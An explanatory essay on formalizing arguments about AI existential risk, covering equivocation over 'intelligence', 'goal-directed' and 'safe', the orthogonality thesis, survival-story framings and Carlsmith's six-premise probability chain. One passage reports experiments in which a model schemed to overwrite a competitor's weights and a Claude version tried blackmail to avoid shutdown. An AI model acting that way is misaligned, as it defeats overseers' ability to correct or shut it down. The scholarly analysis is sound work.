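# Formalizing AI risk arguments: what it reveals about shifting meanings, and where formal results are cited for more than they prove

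## What it means to formalize an argument, and where a meaning can still shift

Arguments about AI risk concern whether advanced artificial intelligence could do very serious harm, including causing human extinction. Most people meet these arguments in ordinary language. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the best-known one roughly as follows. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. A system may also become far more capable than people. So if it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers did not intend, it may resist correction and succeed.

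The steps in AI risk arguments sound plausible, but they use words such as "goal" and "capable" that have several meanings. To formalize an argument is to restate it as explicit premises with fixed definitions, or as a mathematical theorem. Philosophers and computer scientists have done this for arguments that AI is dangerous and arguments that it is not, and have found gaps in both. People also cite some of the resulting theorems as proving more than they do.

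### Validity, soundness and equivocation

An argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid or unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in an argument for or against AI risk does not show that its conclusion is false.

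Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow only if the difference goes unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means the point where life stops in the first premise and the purpose of life in the second. If a different word is used for each sense, the conclusion no longer follows.

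Someone might argue that a system that generalizes will work in places it has never encountered, that a particular skin-cancer classifier generalizes, and that it will therefore work in a hospital it has never encountered. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that "generalization" has a technical sense, doing well on test data after learning from training data, and a looser sense, carrying over to a new population or to the world outside the experiment. The evidence usually shows that the classifier generalizes in the technical sense, but the conclusion about the hospital needs evidence for the looser one, and the meaning can shift between them without anyone being dishonest.

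### Premise chains and theorems

Writers on AI risk formalize arguments in two main ways. One is a premise chain, which lays out an argument as numbered steps, sometimes with a probability for each step given that the earlier ones hold, as in Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability that all the steps hold, so three steps at 0.8 each come to about 0.51.

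Swoboda and colleagues set out the arguments of AI risk critics as premises and conclusions, without assigning probabilities. A common complaint in the press is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does today. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that this talk has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debate while pushing self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislating for future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise, as Swoboda and colleagues do. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

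Writing the steps down also requires choosing definitions. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk interchangeably. They defined existential risk as extinction, while acknowledging that philosophers also include a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia. Their definition excludes those outcomes, but it makes clear that an argument that AI will not kill everyone does not show that AI will not produce a lasting dystopia.

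To prove a theorem, an author has to define every term, list every assumption and derive the conclusion from these alone. The author also has to choose between "all", "most" and "some", which ordinary prose tends to leave out. "AI systems seek power" could mean any of the three. If all systems of a kind seek power, the next one built will too, but if only some do, nothing follows about the next one. "Most" supports a prediction only when the next system resembles a random draw from the group. When there are infinitely many possible cases, someone also has to decide how to count them. The power-seeking theorems, which concern "most" goals, depend heavily on that decision.

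### Policy, reward and utility

Many of the theorems describe an agent, meaning anything that receives information and picks actions, and they share a small vocabulary.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. For a robot in a corridor, it might be "move forward if nobody is close, otherwise stop". A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, such as 10 for reaching the far end, minus 100 for hitting someone and 0 for everything else. During training, an algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The definition leaves open whether the trained robot wants a high score or has any wants at all.

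A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but these numbers represent what an agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act makes each one:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values being dry but burdened with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. The lower half of the table uses different numbers but keeps the same order of preference.

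| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Take it, new numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it, new numbers | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The walker should take the umbrella with the original numbers but leave it at home with the new ones. So a utility function represents the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

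An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be represented as picking the option with the highest expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, so a person who acts from habit counts as one if the habit fits some set of utilities and probabilities. The word "utility" has also changed meaning. Bentham and Mill used it for pleasure or happiness, while decision theorists today usually use it for preference. Those preferences can be entirely unselfish, so "the system maximizes utility" does not imply that the system is greedy.

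### A toy example with both shifts

Suppose a warehouse manager argues:

1. The delivery robot is safe.
2. A safe machine can work among people without a guard.
3. So the robot can work among people without a guard.

Asked about premise 1, the manager points to a month of tests in which the robot never left its marked lane, so "safe" there means that the robot keeps to its lane. But in premise 2, "safe" has to mean that the machine will not injure anyone. If we replace the word with these definitions, the argument becomes: the robot keeps to its lane; a machine that will not injure anyone can work without a guard; so the robot can work without a guard. The conclusion no longer follows. The meaning of "safe" shifts between premises, and formalizing exposes this because both uses of the word are written down.

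To improve on this, the engineers divide a corridor into cells and let d be the distance in cells from the robot to the nearest person ahead, so d = 0 when the two share a cell. The robot's policy is to move forward one cell if d is at least 2 and otherwise to stop. The engineers define "safe" as "d never reaches 0" and prove that the robot is safe if d is at least 1 at the start and people stand still. This holds because the robot moves only when d is at least 2, and each move lowers d by 1, so d is at least 1 after every move.

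That proof is correct, and "safe" keeps one meaning throughout. Then the manager puts up a poster announcing that mathematics has proved the robot safe, and the workers take this to mean that it will not hurt them. That is the informal claim, the ordinary-language statement that people cite the theorem to support. It needs assumptions that the proof does not establish: that people in the warehouse stand still, that the sensor always reports d correctly, and that sharing a cell with the robot is the only way to get hurt.

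People move, so if d is 2 and a worker steps forward just as the robot does, they end up in the same cell. A careful reader could catch this problem because the engineers listed standing still as an assumption. The assumption that the sensor works is harder to spot because the engineers built it into the model without mentioning it. The theorem also doesn't cover a box falling off the robot onto someone's foot.

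Together these conditions make up the bridge premise, the usually unstated assumption needed to get from a formal result to an informal claim about real systems. A bridge premise is about the world and can be false, whereas many ordinary arguments omit a premise harmlessly. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" omits the premise that bachelors are unmarried, which is true by definition.

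Checking the proof again will not reveal the problem, because only one use of "safe" appears in the theorem. The other is on the poster or in the reader's head. The meaning can still shift even when a computer has verified every line of the proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Writing out the bridge premise as a numbered step after the theorem does help. The argument is then a premise chain again, and people who know the warehouse can dispute the step.

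The economist Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, called writing that leaves this gap open "mathiness", a mixture of words and symbols with room for slippage between them. Romer was defending mathematics done properly, as in Robert Solow's growth theory. There, Romer argued, the word "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, to national accounts data, and to machines anyone can look at. Romer contrasted this with a later model that has an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe.

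Lipton and Steinhardt found the same habit in machine learning, including in their own papers. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It contains a theorem about convex problems, in which any low point is the lowest point, but the paper is mainly about problems without that property. The proof also turned out to be wrong. Another example is the "no free lunch" theorem, which researchers often cite to justify methods without guarantees, even though it does not rule out methods that have them.

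### Replacing a vague word with an exact one

The engineers' definition of "safe" is an example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. In 1950 Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept: it should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems) and simple. The similarity could be quite loose. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because the narrower concept served biology better.

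Carnap's work on the word "confirm" shows what formalizing a concept can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* recounts how Carl Hempel combined some apparent truisms about evidence and reached the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. For example, let E be "this coin landed heads" and H be "it is raining in Oslo". Learning E makes "E and H" more likely, so E confirms "E and H". If whatever confirms a statement also confirms what follows from it, then E also confirms H, and the coin landing heads confirms that it is raining in Oslo.

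Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms". Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely if it leaves that probability above some threshold, say 0.9. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and a fair coin lands heads. Heads incrementally confirms "heads and rain" by raising its probability from 0.15 to 0.30, but the probability of rain stays at 0.30. The rule that evidence confirming a statement also confirms whatever follows from it holds only for absolute confirmation, since a consequence is always at least as probable as the statement it follows from. The definitions showed that the paradox came from switching between the two meanings. Carnap himself had confused them in parts of the first edition of the book that set out the theory.

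Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language is more precise. That reply seems right for "confirm", but it helps the warehouse workers much less, because their question about getting hurt was already clear enough and a theorem about d answers a different question.

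In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) describe a basic test of whether a formal version is faithful, which is to compare what falls under it with what falls under the original concept. The engineers' definition of "safe" wrongly includes a robot that drops boxes on people and wrongly excludes one that brushes harmlessly against a sleeve. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that some mismatch is unavoidable and even desirable, because a formal version that matched the original perfectly would teach nobody anything new. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization.

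The text of a whole argument may also support several readings. Baumgartner and Lampert (2008), in *Adequate Formalization*, stress that a formalization starts from someone's informal interpretation of the words, which depends on context. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer plausible reconstructions without attributing the premises to any particular critic, so a critic can fairly deny having claimed them. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, propose judging a formal version by the inferences it allows. If it allows an inference that competent speakers reject, the formalizer revises either the formal version or the judgment about the inference, and repeats this until the two agree.

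None of these tests is a proof. Dutilh Novaes and Reck, citing the Carnap scholar A. W. Carus, explain that one side of the comparison is an informal concept, so its relation to the other side cannot be precise. The engineers could add walking people and faulty sensors to their model and prove a stronger theorem, which would be well worth doing, but someone would still have to inspect the warehouse to check whether the model matches it.

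## "Intelligence" and "goal-directed": words that change sense between premises

The best-known argument for AI risk may work only if "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
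3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call premise 1 the singularity claim. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named by picturing intelligence and goals as axes at right angles. The thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence does not determine its goals, so a brilliant machine could want only to count grains of sand. The argument needs this premise because otherwise someone could object that a superintelligence would be too wise to hurt anybody.

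### General and instrumental intelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it. But when Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning, or working out how to reach a goal, whatever it is. A chess program has this kind of intelligence, since it searches for winning moves without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

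With the two senses marked, the premises become:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises on this reading, but the conclusion no longer follows. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of what a superintelligence can do, and some other part might affect its goals. Similarly, if any typing speed can go with any political opinion, it doesn't follow that any level of education can, even if every educated person types.

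Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose it means general intelligence in both premises. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone raised to count grains of sand could come to find it pointless. A machine that outperforms people at almost everything should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon want a defender of the argument to explain why the machine, unlike people, could not reflect on its goals, or would not, or would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the new ones.

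Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games far better than any human, and they are not a threat to anyone. In stories about AI risk, a chess program becomes dangerous when its reasoning extends beyond the board, to facts such as that extra computing power would help it win or that it cannot win while switched off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame", and they compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out orders, while the general keeps rethinking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

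Müller and Cannon consider this ability a mark of general intelligence, and ask why a machine that has it would stop short of questioning its goals. Their example is an improved AlphaGo. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual stories, it can think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

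### Does one sense make both premises true?

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because it is hard to name any mental skill that could not serve some goal. Ethical reasoning could serve one too. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could write an excellent essay on ethics if the essay led to more paperclips.

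The example of the general supports Häggström. Giving up a battle serves the aim of winning the war, and a general can change frames without ever asking whether the war is worth winning. Changing frames is therefore a different ability from revising a final goal, one an agent pursues for its own sake. The improved AlphaGo is also thinking about means when it considers its off switch. This gives a reason for the stories' distinction between reasoning about means and revising final goals, but it doesn't show that a real machine would do only the first.

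Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to believe false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that for a machine that cares only about Go, utility depends only on games won. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero, so the statement is false and a superintelligence will not believe it.

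In this reply, "utility" means preference, as it does in decision theory. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors explained that a neighbouring item on the list, about maximal overall utility, used the word in Bentham's sense of pleasure and the absence of pain. In that sense the statement about killing all humans may well be true, and the machine could find that out. Häggström replies that the machine would then agree and carry on, since it cares about Go and not about pleasure. Several people in the discussion made the same point. The orthogonality thesis allows any goals to accompany intelligence, but it doesn't specify which ethical beliefs an intelligent agent will hold.

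Häggström uses a paperclip maximizer to explain why the machine would usually keep its goal even after it understood ethics. If it considered preserving ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. There are exceptions, such as when a stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine switches, and to destroy the heap and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The machine should then switch, but only because that would leave more paperclips.

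The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The only general intelligences anyone has observed are people, and it isn't clear that people have final goals.

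Häggström then says that ethical understanding would change the machine's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but accepts that it would defeat most of the argument for stable goals. Even if it held, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality consists in maximizing pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

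The singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis can both use "intelligence" in the same sense, as the ability to achieve goals in a very wide range of environments, including ones that contain people, power stations and the machine's own hardware. AlphaGo is harmless because it has little of this ability. The singularity claim requires no other kind of intelligence, because escaping human control means achieving goals against opposition. With this definition, the orthogonality thesis is true unless moral knowledge changes what an agent wants.

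This version does not equivocate, but it needs the premise that an agent can understand everything people understand about ethics without changing its goals. Müller and Cannon consider a similar premise, that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, and say that it would need a substantial defence of its own. They are right, and no definition of "intelligence" can provide that defence.

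The difference between "would" and "could" also causes trouble. Premise 1 is that a superintelligence *would* be out of control. In the online discussion, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be. A co-author confirmed that they had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not need such a strong premise.

Premise 2 is that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of reading such claims. One is that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The other is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. A forecast of disaster needs a claim about likelihood, not just possibility. Häggström concludes only that the chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk without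 bringing it to zero. Häggström also puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but bases that figure on arguments in a separate book, not on these two premises.

### From "intelligent" to "extremely powerful"

Another way to deal with an ambiguous word is to stop using it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument that never mentions intelligence:

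1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

The argument is valid. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so it does not matter how the system thinks or whether it reflects on its goals. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs of merely human ability, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous enough. They can also set aside the worry that intelligence is not a single quantity and so cannot be "super".

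They use the premises to sort the ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Premise 1 fails if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. Premise 2 fails if powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have a reason (oversight). The probability of destruction is the probability that all four of these routes to survival fail, where each estimate assumes that the earlier ones have failed. If each route has a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. At 90 percent each it is 0.01 percent, and at 10 percent each it is about 66 percent.

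Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that this method assumes destruction and asks what could save us, whereas most debates assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues say they want to put the burden of proof on sceptics. But starting from destruction can inflate the estimated risk, because any route to survival missing from the list counts as destruction. Another critic, Leonard Dung, suggested a world with many superhuman AIs in which the aligned ones restrain the others, and concluded that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle and were willing to add a fifth survival story, though they doubted that the overestimate was large.

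"Extremely powerful" describes only what AI systems could do, so any claim about what they *will* do has to come from premise 2. The difficulty therefore shifts to two other words.

The first such word is "conflict". One argument against the alignment story is that companies want AI workers that promote their success, which often comes at other companies' expense, so these systems will come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with humans, but those facts alone give no strong reason to expect that states will destroy humanity. A supermarket chain that drives a rival out of business is in conflict with humans in the sense the argument establishes. The conclusion requires conflict that kills or disempowers almost everyone, and Svarc asks for a concrete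 mechanism that leads from the first kind of conflict to the second.

Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. A parent needs some money and influence to look after children, but it doesn't follow that the parent should always seek more. Supporting premise 2 would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity.

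Cappelen and colleagues say they are sympathetic to both points, and they add new premises. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires that each side can hurt the other, and people may be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Over thousands of years, states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. People may also treat AIs with hostility, constantly replacing them and taking the products of their work, which would give AIs more reason to fight. And recent experiments have found misaligned behaviour in leading models. In one, a model plotted to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that define a model) with its own. In another, a version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

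The point about deterrence partly supplies the mechanism that Svarc asked for, since it explains how an ordinary conflict of interests could turn lethal when one side has nothing to fear. But the claim has become weaker. Premise 2 says that extremely powerful AI *will* destroy humanity, while Cappelen and colleagues say in their reply that their challenges only lower the probability that alignment succeeds, and that they never called that probability extremely low. On this reading the two premises are a framework for estimating a risk, which is how most of their paper uses them, and it would be a mistake to quote them as an argument that AI will destroy us.

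The other word is "destroy", which the paper defines to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The definition excludes loss of political control alone, but this is hard to separate from loss of autonomy. In one survival story, AIs take over the Earth and let people flourish "restrictedly" in a sort of wildlife refuge. According to a footnote, this won't fully count as survival on some definitions, because the AIs may severely restrict human autonomy. If people there can no longer make meaningful choices, the outcome counts as destruction on the paper's own definition. Any probability for the alignment story thus depends on how much freedom people have in the refuge.

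Vredenburgh raised another case, in which people survive indefinitely but at a very low level of welfare. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition omits it. They regard the choice of definition as "conceptual engineering", or picking the definition that is most useful for the purpose, which is close to what Carnap meant by explication. That is reasonable, but it makes their probabilities not directly comparable with those of writers who count only extinction.

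### What "goal-directed" has to mean

Both arguments so far take for granted that advanced AI will have goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes this an explicit step:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If goal-directed superhuman systems exist, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
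3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

Grace gives three reasons to believe step 1: goal-directed systems are useful to businesses, training may produce them by accident, and "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them more consistent. Step 2 relies on a system that pursues a goal strongly and consistently enough to try to control everything that might affect it. Grace objects that the reasons for step 1 may support a different property from the one step 2 requires.

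Step 2 relies on "goal-directed" meaning "utility-maximizing". Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube are rivals if both are maximizers and there is not enough energy for both projects, even though everything could be a red cube. Grace calls a system that pushes towards a goal without maximizing utility a "pseudo-agent". Every real system is one, because full maximization takes more computation than any physical machine can do. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

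| Sense of "goal-directed" | What the system does | What favours it in step 1 | Does it support step 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | Always picks what scores best on one utility function | Coherence arguments; some business demand | Yes, for many utility functions |
| Pseudo-agent close to a maximizer | Pursues a goal with some consistency, as people do | Business demand, up to a point; perhaps training | Perhaps; Grace finds humans close enough to be alarming |
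| Weak pseudo-agent | Makes an outcome much more likely in familiar settings, without seeking new routes to it | Business demand for predictable tools; perhaps training | No |

A weak pseudo-agent could be a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house very reliably, but it would not discover that locking the family out keeps the house tidier, because it doesn't search for ways to achieve tidiness. Nothing would push it to become more consistent either, unless one of its rules happened to make it revise itself.

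Businesses have reasons both to want maximizers and to avoid them. A company that gives a system an objective wants the system to work out the details, and a maximizer would do that most thoroughly. But if maximizers cause havoc whenever the objective is slightly wrong, companies have a reason to buy something less ambitious. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. So the more convincingly step 2 shows that maximizers are dangerous, the less business demand supports step 1 in the sense of "goal-directed" that step 2 requires. Grace adds that companies may still go further toward maximizers than is good for everyone, because other people bear some of the harm.

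Coherence arguments point towards maximizers, but Grace doubts that a system would become one smoothly. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, but the inconsistency is now in a different place.

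Grace guessed that the training methods of 2022 produced something more like the rule-following robot, but noted that the worry is about future systems. The experiments that Cappelen and colleagues cite are evidence against extending that guess to newer models. A model that plots to overwrite a competitor is looking for an unusual way to achieve some end. It may still be far from maximizing a single utility function, so it probably belongs in the middle row of the table, where it is least clear whether step 2 follows.

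Even if advanced systems do pursue goals consistently, Grace finds that the usual support for step 2 relies on another word that shifts meaning, "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile because if a description of what people want leaves out boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this shows what happens when a whole component is missing, whereas a system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Similarly, a face drawn without a nose is badly wrong, but image generators rarely leave out the nose. Step 2 requires small errors to be catastrophic, which the boredom example doesn't show. Grace makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' goals, since its real goals could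 be almost anything.

Step 2 also assumes that the goals are long-term. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. Grace presents all of these as gaps, and thinks some can probably be filled.

### Reconstructing thousands of disagreements

Each paper above reconstructs one argument by hand. Three researchers have used language models to do this for almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026, which includes long interviews with many well-known people on both sides of the debate. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. The models summarized what each guest said about AI, turned the summaries into numbered premises leading to conclusions, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition. This produced 1,943 conclusions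 about the risks and effects of AI.

The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, making 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 of these as real disagreements, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. They searched each pair for premises that clashed, and kept as "roots" the clashes that would remain even if the two guests settled the others.

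Claims about causes made up 40 percent of the roots of disagreement and 29 percent of the premises, while forecasts made up 26 percent and 11 percent. Facts and value judgements caused less disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest, and only about 4 percent of the roots were definitions. In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards as they go, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argues that existential risks allow no second chance.

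The low figure for definitions may understate how much ambiguous words matter in this debate. The method compares one guest's premises with another's, so it cannot detect a word that changes meaning within a single guest's argument, which is the fault Müller and Cannon allege. It can also miss differences in meaning between guests. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Air travel is manageable without such a guarantee, so part of their dispute may be over what counts as control, yet the models labelled none of the seven clashes they found between the two as a matter of definition.

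Two doctoral students checked the reconstructions by comparing them with their own, which they made from 30 of the summaries. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains of premises, and they found arguments that the models had missed. After the researchers improved the system, the students reviewed new output for the same 30 summaries, accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and found nothing invented. That is a good result, but the check does not cover anything a model lost or added when it summarized the interviews.

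The models also add premises that a guest left unstated, on the assumption that the guest's argument is coherent. More than 40 percent of the value judgements came from this step. When the investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, the models added the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Andreessen would probably agree, but other guests may never have held the premises the models added. Assuming coherence is especially risky when the aim is to find equivocation, because it may make a muddled argument look sound. The best remedy is to show the reconstruction to people who hold the view, which is how Müller and Cannon learned that "would" was too strong.

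## Carlsmith's six-premise argument for risk from power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for AI risk as six premises and gives a probability for each. Carlsmith, who wrote the report while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lets very little rest on the word "intelligence" and tries to avoid treating AI systems as utility maximizers. The premises are instead about "APS systems", which have three properties:

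- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

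A chess program may plan, but its model of the world contains only a board, so it has no strategic awareness. A system that was brilliant at persuasion but mediocre at chemistry could qualify as an APS system, because such systems don't have to outperform people at everything.

The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
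2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
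5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" loosely to mean an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures human civilization could realistically have, so such a catastrophe need not involve extinction.

A shorter version of the report came out in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reproduces the premises of that version. The six steps are the same, but the wording is briefer. The 2021 premise on alignment difficulty describes systems that seek power in unintended ways. In the 2025 wording, this becomes a contrast between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, as in the abstract of the 2021 report, which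 leaves the reader to fill in more of the meaning.

### The numbers

Carlsmith gave Timelines 65 percent, Incentives 80 percent and Alignment difficulty 40 percent. The main doubt about Incentives was that specialized tools might together do most jobs without any system that plans and understands power. On Alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any physically possible circumstances, but was much less sure it would be hard to build one that wouldn't seek power in the circumstances it actually met, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems.

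High-impact failures got 65 percent, with the remainder coming largely from the hope that smaller accidents would prompt people to act first. Disempowerment got 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas and there is a long way from there to the loss of human control. Catastrophe got 95 percent. Multiplied together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

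Carlsmith's report estimates the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent, but he called the number unstable. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note doesn't give new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones he had revised.

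The chain is useful partly because readers can change the probability of a single step. Someone who now considers Timelines certain can replace 65 percent with 100 percent, which raises the product from 5.1 percent to about 7.9 percent if the other probabilities stay the same.

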